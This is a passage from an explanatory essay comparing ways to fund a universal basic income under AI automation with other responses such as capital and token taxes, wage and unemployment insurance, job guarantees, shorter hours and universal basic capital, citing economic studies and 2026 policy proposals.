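| AI does some essential tasks alone, but not others | Human thinking and physical capital | Workers and owners of capital, after a larger and possibly longer rise in inequality |
| AI does all essential tasks | Physical capital, including compute and robots | Owners of capital receive nearly everything |

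In all three, AI software eventually earns almost nothing, though its share of income may first rise sharply. Copying a program costs little, so software becomes abundant while the hardware to run it, or the people to work with it, remain scarce.

A token tax charges for the units of text or other output that an AI model produces. At first it could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. In the long run it would raise almost nothing, as software's share of income disappears. Taxes on consumption, land and energy would still raise revenue, but Growiec and colleagues expect them to reduce inequality less than a capital tax would.

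How a government funds a UBI therefore matters as much as the payment. An equal payment to everyone narrows the relative income gap between rich and poor but leaves the dollar gap unchanged. To shrink the dollar gap, the government has to take more from the rich than from the poor. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only two approaches would reduce inequality effectively under full automation: a UBI that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income, and universal basic capital, which gives everyone an ownership stake in productive assets.

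Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in universal basic capital because it changes who owns the machines, while a tax-funded UBI leaves ownership as it was. They predict that under a UBI, owners would still have reasons to hide their income, move assets abroad and lobby for the UBI to grow more slowly than their profits, though they call this prediction speculative. Universal basic capital also requires that people be unable to sell their stakes, because ownership could otherwise become concentrated again.

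The model is more useful for ranking tax bases than for setting tax rates. The main objection to heavy taxes on capital is that people would save and invest less, and the model gives little indication of how much less. The result for token taxes also depends on software becoming cheap, but a company that controlled the only good AI model could keep earning a great deal from it.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes partly because they look for ways to raise money that do the least damage to investment, while Growiec and colleagues look for those that most reduce inequality. The two papers agree that taxes on wages would become less important and that consumption taxes would not be enough if AI systems used much of the output themselves.

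### When foreigners own the AI

A country can lose its wage-tax base without gaining much capital income to tax. Suppose wages have fallen to 20 in a country that produces 100, and the other 80 goes to the owners of capital and AI. If foreigners own half of that capital and AI, residents receive only 60, of which 40 is capital income. Raising 15 from residents' capital income would require a 37.5 per cent tax. If the country could also tax the capital income foreigners earn there, a rate of 18.75 per cent would be enough.

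Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership may make such a country look more equal, because the richest owners live elsewhere, but its people are still poorer. The result would be the same if AI systems controlled the income instead of foreigners.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* gives the example of Britain, where the government loses income tax if AI replaces junior analysts, while OpenAI or Anthropic may record the profits in another country. In the simulation, a government that relies on income tax ends up with little net wealth. If it also taxes digital sales and payments sent abroad, it can cover the support for displaced workers, and public savings grow to more than twice annual output.

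That result depends on the foreign companies paying the levy out of their profits. If British customers have no good alternative, the companies could raise their prices, and Britons would then pay for much of their own safety net. One advantage of a levy based on sales is that a company cannot move its customers to a tax haven. Growiec and colleagues think that taxing capital would often require international agreements.

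### Affording it now and after large growth

Faster growth would help the federal budget, but probably not enough to pay for a UBI soon. Dynan and colleagues simulate the budget over 30 years in four AI scenarios, none of which includes a UBI. In the most disruptive scenario, output ends up 35 per cent higher than without AI's extra boost, many people lose their jobs permanently, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth.

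Without the extra growth, federal debt would rise from 101 per cent of GDP to 175 per cent. The growth would lower that final figure by 49 points, to 126 per cent. The reduction would be 94 points if workers in the top fifth shared the gains, because the government taxes their pay more heavily than capital income. If the government borrowed to fund a UBI costing a tenth of GDP each year, the added debt would cancel out the 49-point reduction in about five years.

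Other researchers have modelled how households would respond to a UBI over many years. Dynan and colleagues report that the predicted effects on work and the wider economy vary between models.

With much larger growth, the sums look different. In the next example, a UBI costs 10 out of an output of 100 today. It can either keep the same purchasing power or rise in line with output:

| | Today | Output doubles | Output grows tenfold |
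|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Labour share | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Wage tax for a fixed payment | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Capital tax for a fixed payment | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Wage tax for a payment that rises with output | 20% | 50% | 200%, which is impossible |
| Capital tax for a payment that rises with output | 20% | 12.5% | 10.5% |

In the last column, a 1 per cent tax on capital income would fund today's $12,000 for everyone. But the payment would fall from a tenth of output per adult to a hundredth. If rents had risen along with the owners' incomes, it might no longer cover the rent on a room. A payment that keeps up with output would avoid this, but only a tax on capital or on what its owners spend could fund it.

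The period before that growth arrives is likely to be harder. In Jackson and Kanik's model, AI lowers some workers' pay before a monopoly AI company earns enough profit to compensate them. A profit tax alone raises too little at first, so the government also has to tax the people whose skills are needed to build AI, since their pay is rising. As AI improves, profits eventually grow large enough to cover the losses. If AI companies compete, the tax on those skilled workers rises and later falls when the aim is only to restore what the losers could buy before, but has to keep rising for everyone to gain equally.

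## Basic income compared with other responses

A government that can fund a basic income still has to decide whether that is the best use of the money. Retraining, guaranteed jobs and shares in companies would also give people purchasing power, and some would cost much less. The choice depends mainly on how much decently paid work people can still find.

### The case for paying everyone

Under a UBI, nobody has to prove why they are short of money. Suppose AI costs four people income: a call centre replaces a worker with an AI system, a travel agent's employer closes because its rivals have automated, a freelance translator's clients start paying half as much, and a graduate can't find a first job. A scheme for workers displaced by AI might cover only the call-centre worker, and only if the employer gave the real reason for the dismissal. Ordinary unemployment insurance would usually cover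 the travel agent too, but not the translator, who still has work, or the graduate, who has no earnings record.

The graduate's case matters because the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had mostly stopped hiring young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing them. A benefit paid only after a layoff would miss most of that effect.

Unemployment benefits also generally require people to look for work, which wastes their time if there are no jobs. In *AI, the Future of Work*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) argues that an unconditional payment would support unpaid care and community work and give people breathing room between jobs. A basic income would also keep up household spending, although governments have other ways to do that.

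Some free-market economists also support a basic income. The Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, had long favoured it as a simpler form of welfare. Its paper *Basic income and AI-induced unemployment* extends the case to AGI, assuming that no new jobs with a liveable income replace the old ones. In that case, the usual worry about people working less would matter little.

### Spreading the money thinly

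If only some people lose work, a UBI gives most of its money to people who have not lost work. Suppose machines displace 10 per cent of America's 269.8 million adults. Paying those 27 million people $30,000 a year each would cost about $810 billion. A UBI of $1,000 a month for every adult would cost four times as much and give each displaced adult only $12,000 a year. The targeted benefit would cost as much as the UBI only if 40 per cent of adults lost their work ($12,000 / $30,000).

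A flat payment is also poor insurance for people who lose well-paid jobs. Someone who used to earn $60,000 and took out a mortgage based on that income would get a fifth of their old pay.

Supporters can reply that taxes take the money back from people who are still doing well, so the gross cost exaggerates the waste. The targeted scheme would also have to identify the 27 million, which brings back the problem of the translator and the graduate. A negative income tax avoids much of this problem because it pays people according to how little they earn, whatever the reason. But it does not replace a large salary either, so a country might still want insurance for people who lose one.

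### What a job provides besides pay

The American magazine Life (1964) replied to the Triple Revolution memorandum in an August 1964 editorial. The magazine expected people to find it harder to replace the discipline of work than to get used to being richer, and quoted the economist Roy Harrod on a man given leisure: "He will not rest content with fun and games."

The classic evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers did less once they had unlimited free time. They borrowed fewer library books than when they had jobs, and many of the men drifted slowly through the streets. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose and a place in society. But the villagers had become very poor, so their apathy might have come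 from lack of money.

Later research better separates the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men before and after they lost their jobs and found that their life satisfaction fell much more than their lost income could explain. In a refugee camp in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly gave some Rohingya refugees cash and others paid work of equal value. Psychological well-being improved substantially more among those given work, and about two-thirds of them were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

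The refugees had few other ways to spend their time, so the result may not apply to people with more choices. Some of the harm of unemployment also comes from other people's expectations. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no job. Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy where more people around them were out of work. If most adults lived without wages, the shame might fade, but they would still need company and a weekly routine.

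A UBI lets people find these things in voluntary work, study or a business, but it does not provide them. American recipients in the OpenResearch trial mostly used their extra time for leisure. This supports public spending on clubs, colleges and useful work as well as on cash payments. It is a weak reason to withhold the cash, because the villagers of Marienthal would have been better off with the money.

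### Rents

Landlords could take part of a basic income by raising rents. Gabrielle Fack estimated that after French governments extended housing benefit in the 1990s, each extra euro of benefit raised recipients' rents by about 78 cents. Recipients could spend the benefit only on housing, and the supply of homes responded slowly.

The effect of a UBI should be smaller because people can spend the money on anything. Suppose tenants spend a quarter of any extra income on housing and nobody builds new homes. A payment of $1,000 a month would then raise rents by up to $250 per adult, leaving tenants $750 for everything else. Where homes are very scarce, tenants competing for them might lose more than a quarter of the payment to higher rents.

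More building would reduce the problem, and a tax on land value could recover some of what landlords gained. People who didn't need to live near an employer could move to cheaper places. The government could also provide housing and food directly, which Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, call universal basic services. This would protect recipients from rising prices, but officials would decide more of what people consumed.

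### Depending on people who no longer need workers

Under a UBI, people would depend on the government to keep paying them, and the government would depend on the owners of machines to keep paying tax. Trammell and Ho describe why some people think this could not last. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because employers needed literate workers in towns, who could organise a strike if they were ignored. People would lose this leverage once robots did the work, because a strike would no longer cost the owners anything.

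Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour employers hardly value, especially the old. Governments can also keep taxing the rich, because the taxes some wealthy people pay fund the courts that make other wealthy people pay.

The example of pensions is only partly reassuring. Most voters have parents or expect to grow old themselves, so they have a personal reason to protect pensions. The owner of a robot factory would have little reason to expect to live on a basic income. Pensioners can also say that they paid in, which people who had never had a job could not. Votes would still matter, but people would have lost one of the ways they now defend them.

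### Help for people between jobs

Retraining can work while employers have vacancies to fill. Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme that mainly offers training to workers displaced by trade, and found that it raised their total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. The yearly gains faded by the end of that period, which suggests that workers may have to retrain more than once. Retraining will not help if machines can do the new work before the worker has learned it.

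Unemployment insurance gives people time to look for a job, but in the United States it has gaps even for ordinary layoffs. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that many freelancers neither pay in nor receive benefits, and that because employers' contributions are capped, firms with many layoffs may not pay the full cost of those layoffs. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment, and that researchers attribute this to differences in state rules. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a national minimum benefit.

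Better rules would help, but insurance paid for by workers becomes expensive when many people claim at once:

contribution rate = share of pay replaced × people claiming / people working

If the scheme replaces half of pay and 5 per cent of workers are claiming, the remaining workers have to contribute 2.6 per cent of their pay. The rate rises to 12.5 per cent when 20 per cent are claiming and to 50 per cent when half are. At that point, the scheme would need funding from a source other than wages.

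Wage insurance covers people who find a new job at lower pay. In 2001 the economists Lori Kletzer and Robert Litan proposed replacing half of the lost pay for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 a year. Someone who moved from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would get the full $10,000. The payment rewards people for taking a job quickly. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that a similar American scheme for older workers displaced by trade increased employment in the short run and raised their total earnings.

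Litan now proposes transition insurance against AI in particular, and estimates its cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution. Transition insurance can be much cheaper than a UBI because it pays only people who have suffered a loss, and for a limited time. Like retraining, though, it depends on there being a job at the end of the transition.

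Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Workers would then deal with a union when they most needed help, which he hopes would rebuild the labour movement. The plan is meant to increase workers' power while employers still need them. If employers stopped needing workers, unions could still organise voters but would have little to bargain with.

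### Guaranteed jobs and shorter hours

Under a job guarantee, the government offers work at a fixed wage to anyone who wants it. The 1966 automation commission and the Freedom Budget both proposed a version. In May 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, revived the idea of mass public employment in an article for The American Prospect. He warned of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression and wanted money from AI to fund the jobs.

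In 2020 the regional employment service in Marienthal, the village Jahoda studied, began offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for over a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner compared people who started early with similar people who had to wait. The jobs raised participants' incomes, gave their days more structure and improved their social standing, but did not change their physical health. The trial was small, but it supports the view that work can supply what Marienthal lost when the factory closed.

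Most people outside the village still had ordinary jobs, but if machines could do nearly everything, a job guarantee would become an expensive way to hand out money. In the kitchen example, a machine can do an hour of a cook's work for 50 cents. A public kitchen that hired the cook at $15 an hour would be paying 50 cents for meals and $14.50 as a benefit, and the cook would have to turn up to receive it. That may still be worth doing if people value the job for its own sake or the public wants a person to do it, as with keeping lonely people company. Otherwise, giving the cook the same $15 without requiring the work would leave them freer.

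Shorter hours spread the remaining work among more people. If employers need only 3,200 hours a week, they can hire 80 people for 40 hours or 100 people for 32. At the same hourly rate, each of the 100 earns a fifth less than a 40-hour worker, so the policy spreads the lost income across more workers without replacing it. The policy also works only if employers can split the work. Jennifer Hunt found that when German unions won shorter weeks in the 1980s and 1990s, hourly pay rose to make up for the lost hours and employment did not clearly increase.

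A government can top up pay instead. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* recommends wage insurance and Kurzarbeit, Germany's short-time work scheme. Under Kurzarbeit, a firm in trouble cuts hours rather than staff, and the state normally replaces 60 per cent of the net pay workers lose, or 67 per cent if they have children. A childless worker on €3,000 a month who moves to half-time would receive about €2,400. The scheme suits a slump, when the hours are likely to come back, but if automation has permanently removed them, it pays firms to delay the change.

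### Giving people capital

Life also argued in 1964 that workers should own the machines that replaced them. It compared this to the Homestead Acts, which gave land to settlers when land was the main form of capital. The editorial drew on a plan by the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler, in which people would borrow from banks to buy newly issued shares. A government-backed Capital Diffusion Insurance Corporation would guarantee the loans, much as the Federal Housing Administration insures mortgages.

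Suppose someone borrows $10,000 at 5 per cent interest to buy shares that pay 8 per cent in dividends. The $800 a year pays off the loan in about 20 years, and after that the owner keeps the dividends. If the shares paid only 5 per cent, the dividends would just cover the interest and the loan would never shrink. The plan works best when machines are profitable, and it has to start long before wages fall.

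James Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Bureau of Standards, designed a collective version in his 1976 book *Peoples' Capitalism*. A National Mutual Fund would borrow from the Federal Reserve, invest the money in automated industry and pay the profits to every adult as dividends. He proposed compulsory saving to keep the extra spending from driving up prices.

Current proposals differ mainly in who controls the shares. A public fund, or sovereign wealth fund, owns them on everyone's behalf and pays out the profits or spends them on services. Universal basic capital gives each person their own stake. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Garman under which large firms would hand part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Contributions could depend on domestic sales, so that firms could not avoid them by moving abroad.

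Owning shares protects people if a company moves to another country, because they still receive dividends even if their government can no longer tax the company. Trammell and Ho add that shareholders can vote on how a company behaves. They also discuss giving people a switch to turn off part of the equipment, as workers now withdraw their labour in a strike. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but it shows how little physical control a legal share gives. A government that could abolish a UBI could also confiscate shares or change the rules to remove their voting rights.

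People could use a basic income to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might not leave that choice to them. Some people would save too little, a few very rich owners could become a danger to everyone else, and large funds can invest more cheaply than small savers. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s illustrates the first two. The government gave citizens vouchers for state companies, many people soon sold theirs for very little, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. This is why Growiec and colleagues do not think people should be able to sell their stakes.

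To pay every American adult $12,000 a year from a 5 per cent return, such a fund would need about $65 trillion, more than a third of all household wealth. If the government invested $300 billion a year, roughly 1 per cent of GDP, a fund earning 5 per cent above inflation would reach about $20 trillion after 30 years. It could then pay each of today's adults about $3,700 a year, or more if machines had raised the return on capital.

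Employee ownership could also affect how much firms automate. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, giving workers a share of the profits partly corrects firms' incentive to automate too much, because some of the profit goes to people who spend it in the same market. Retraining also partly corrects this incentive, but a basic income does not.

### The DeepMind Institute's evaluation

The DeepMind Institute has published an evaluation of eleven such policies. The institute belongs to Google DeepMind, which launched it publicly on 16 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that its three directors are senior figures at the laboratory and at Google. The institute says its essays "should not be read as Google's official view".

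In *Economic Policy for AGI*, dated 9 July 2026, the Google DeepMind economists Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas judge policies by their effect on people's welfare and resilience, how much agency and democratic power they give people, how feasible they are, and whether they would last across different futures. These standards can conflict. Retraining is easy to introduce but would not last if machines could learn every new job. Universal basic capital could give people more power than a UBI, but a large transfer of shares would be much harder to get through a legislature.

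*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, examines 24 policies on work, welfare and tax in conditions ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy without human labour. It recommends introducing measures in phases, centred on a negative income tax, with industrial policy aimed at particular sectors.

The paper calls this a "least regret" strategy, one that should do reasonably well however the future turns out. The researchers assessed the policies with an automated system of several agents. This method quickly compares many policies on the same criteria, but it doesn't show how any of them affected real households. Google would also pay some of the taxes that could fund these policies.

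### Who supports what in 2026

On 13 July, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published a four-sentence open letter with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel prizewinners. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the letter warns of possible "large-scale job displacement" and calls for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. The passages ABC News quotes do not mention basic income or any other specific policy, so the letter shows wide concern about AI but not support for basic income.

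Leaders of AI companies have been more willing to suggest a remedy. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed taxing large companies and land to pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade, partly in shares. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper also favours shared ownership. According to Claw Times, the paper proposes a public wealth fund that pays citizens directly, a shift from taxing labour to taxing capital, and subsidies for a four-day week.

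Trammell and Ho list Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and Geoffrey Hinton among those who have endorsed a UBI. Musk often speaks of a "universal high income", a phrase that assumes machines will make society very rich but doesn't specify who would pay the tax to fund it.

Anthropic's proposals depend on how severe the disruption is. For a disruption short of mass unemployment, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular sectors and basic needs. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the company would consider basic income, public wealth funds and ways of sharing equity, though it says it is less certain about the right answers in that case.

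*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution offered by AI companies "cannot work", because people usually win social contracts by demanding them from the powerful. This is too strong as a general rule, since governments have sometimes introduced benefits before anyone forced them to. But what a company offers before it has to pay is weak evidence of what it will accept later.

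Mureithi reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz thinks the question of basic income deserves serious consideration. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, went further, suggesting that an unconditional basic income could cushion the disruption. Mureithi supports basic income and is summarising an article by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, so the ministers' own words may have been more guarded. Neither statement commits the government to anything. Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and perhaps create as many. The losses would average about 53,000 jobs a year in a workforce of about 46 million, a mild displacement.

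Opponents of UBI also disagree with one another. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Phil Gramm, an economist and former Republican senator, and Michael Solon reject a guaranteed minimum income, new training schemes and unemployment aid. They argue that such programmes have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* calls for government to do more for workers, but sets "universal economic dignity" as the goal instead of a UBI. Daron Acemoglu called UBI a bad idea in a 2019 article and preferred a negative income tax and policies that create good jobs. He compared UBI to the bread and circuses that Roman rulers used to keep the public quiet. An unnamed critic quoted by Life in 1964 had made a similar complaint, calling the guaranteed income a middle-class plot to keep the poor in their place.

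Many of these people are picturing different futures. Gramm's objection assumes that idle workers could find jobs, while Musk's forecast assumes that machines will do nearly everything, so each could be right about the economy he has in mind.

### Mild, partial and full displacement

In the table, displacement is mild if most people who lose a job soon find a similar one. It is partial if many find only worse-paid work or none, and full if hardly anyone can live on wages.

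| Response | Mild | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Useful where there are vacancies | Mostly changes who gets the remaining jobs | Fails |
| Unemployment and wage insurance | Good fit | Needs longer benefits and money from outside wages | Fails |
| Shorter hours | Useful in a slump | Shares out work, at lower pay unless the state adds to it | Too little work to share |
| Job guarantee | Needed by few people | Good fit if there is useful work to do | Mainly a cash benefit with set hours |
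| Negative income tax | Tops up low pay | Grows as pay falls | Works if capital pays for it |
| Universal basic income | Costly and thinly spread | Reaches everyone but replaces little of a good salary | Works if capital pays for it |
| Public fund or universal basic capital | Pays little at first | Supplements wages | Works if the fund is large enough |

If displacement is mild, the cheapest sensible response is better unemployment insurance, with wage insurance for people who have to accept lower pay. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* supports such simple measures because other jobs absorbed displaced workers in the past. Current American figures fit mild displacement best, except that young people are having trouble getting a first job in exposed occupations, and insurance based on past earnings does little for them.

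Partial displacement is the hardest case to plan for, because policy has to support people who can't find jobs without discouraging others from taking the jobs that remain. A negative income tax does both fairly well, since it pays more as wages fall but still leaves people better off with a job than without one. Public jobs could help those who want work as well as money.

Under full displacement, an NIT and a UBI would be nearly the same for people without property, since both would pay them the full amount. Retraining and work-based insurance would be of little use. Most people's living standards would depend on what share of the income from capital they received and whether they could keep that share.

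A public fund is worth starting early, even though it would pay little for many years. If wages never collapse, citizens will still own some useful savings. A government that waits until wages collapse will have no time to build a fund and will have to take a large stake from existing owners when they are most powerful.
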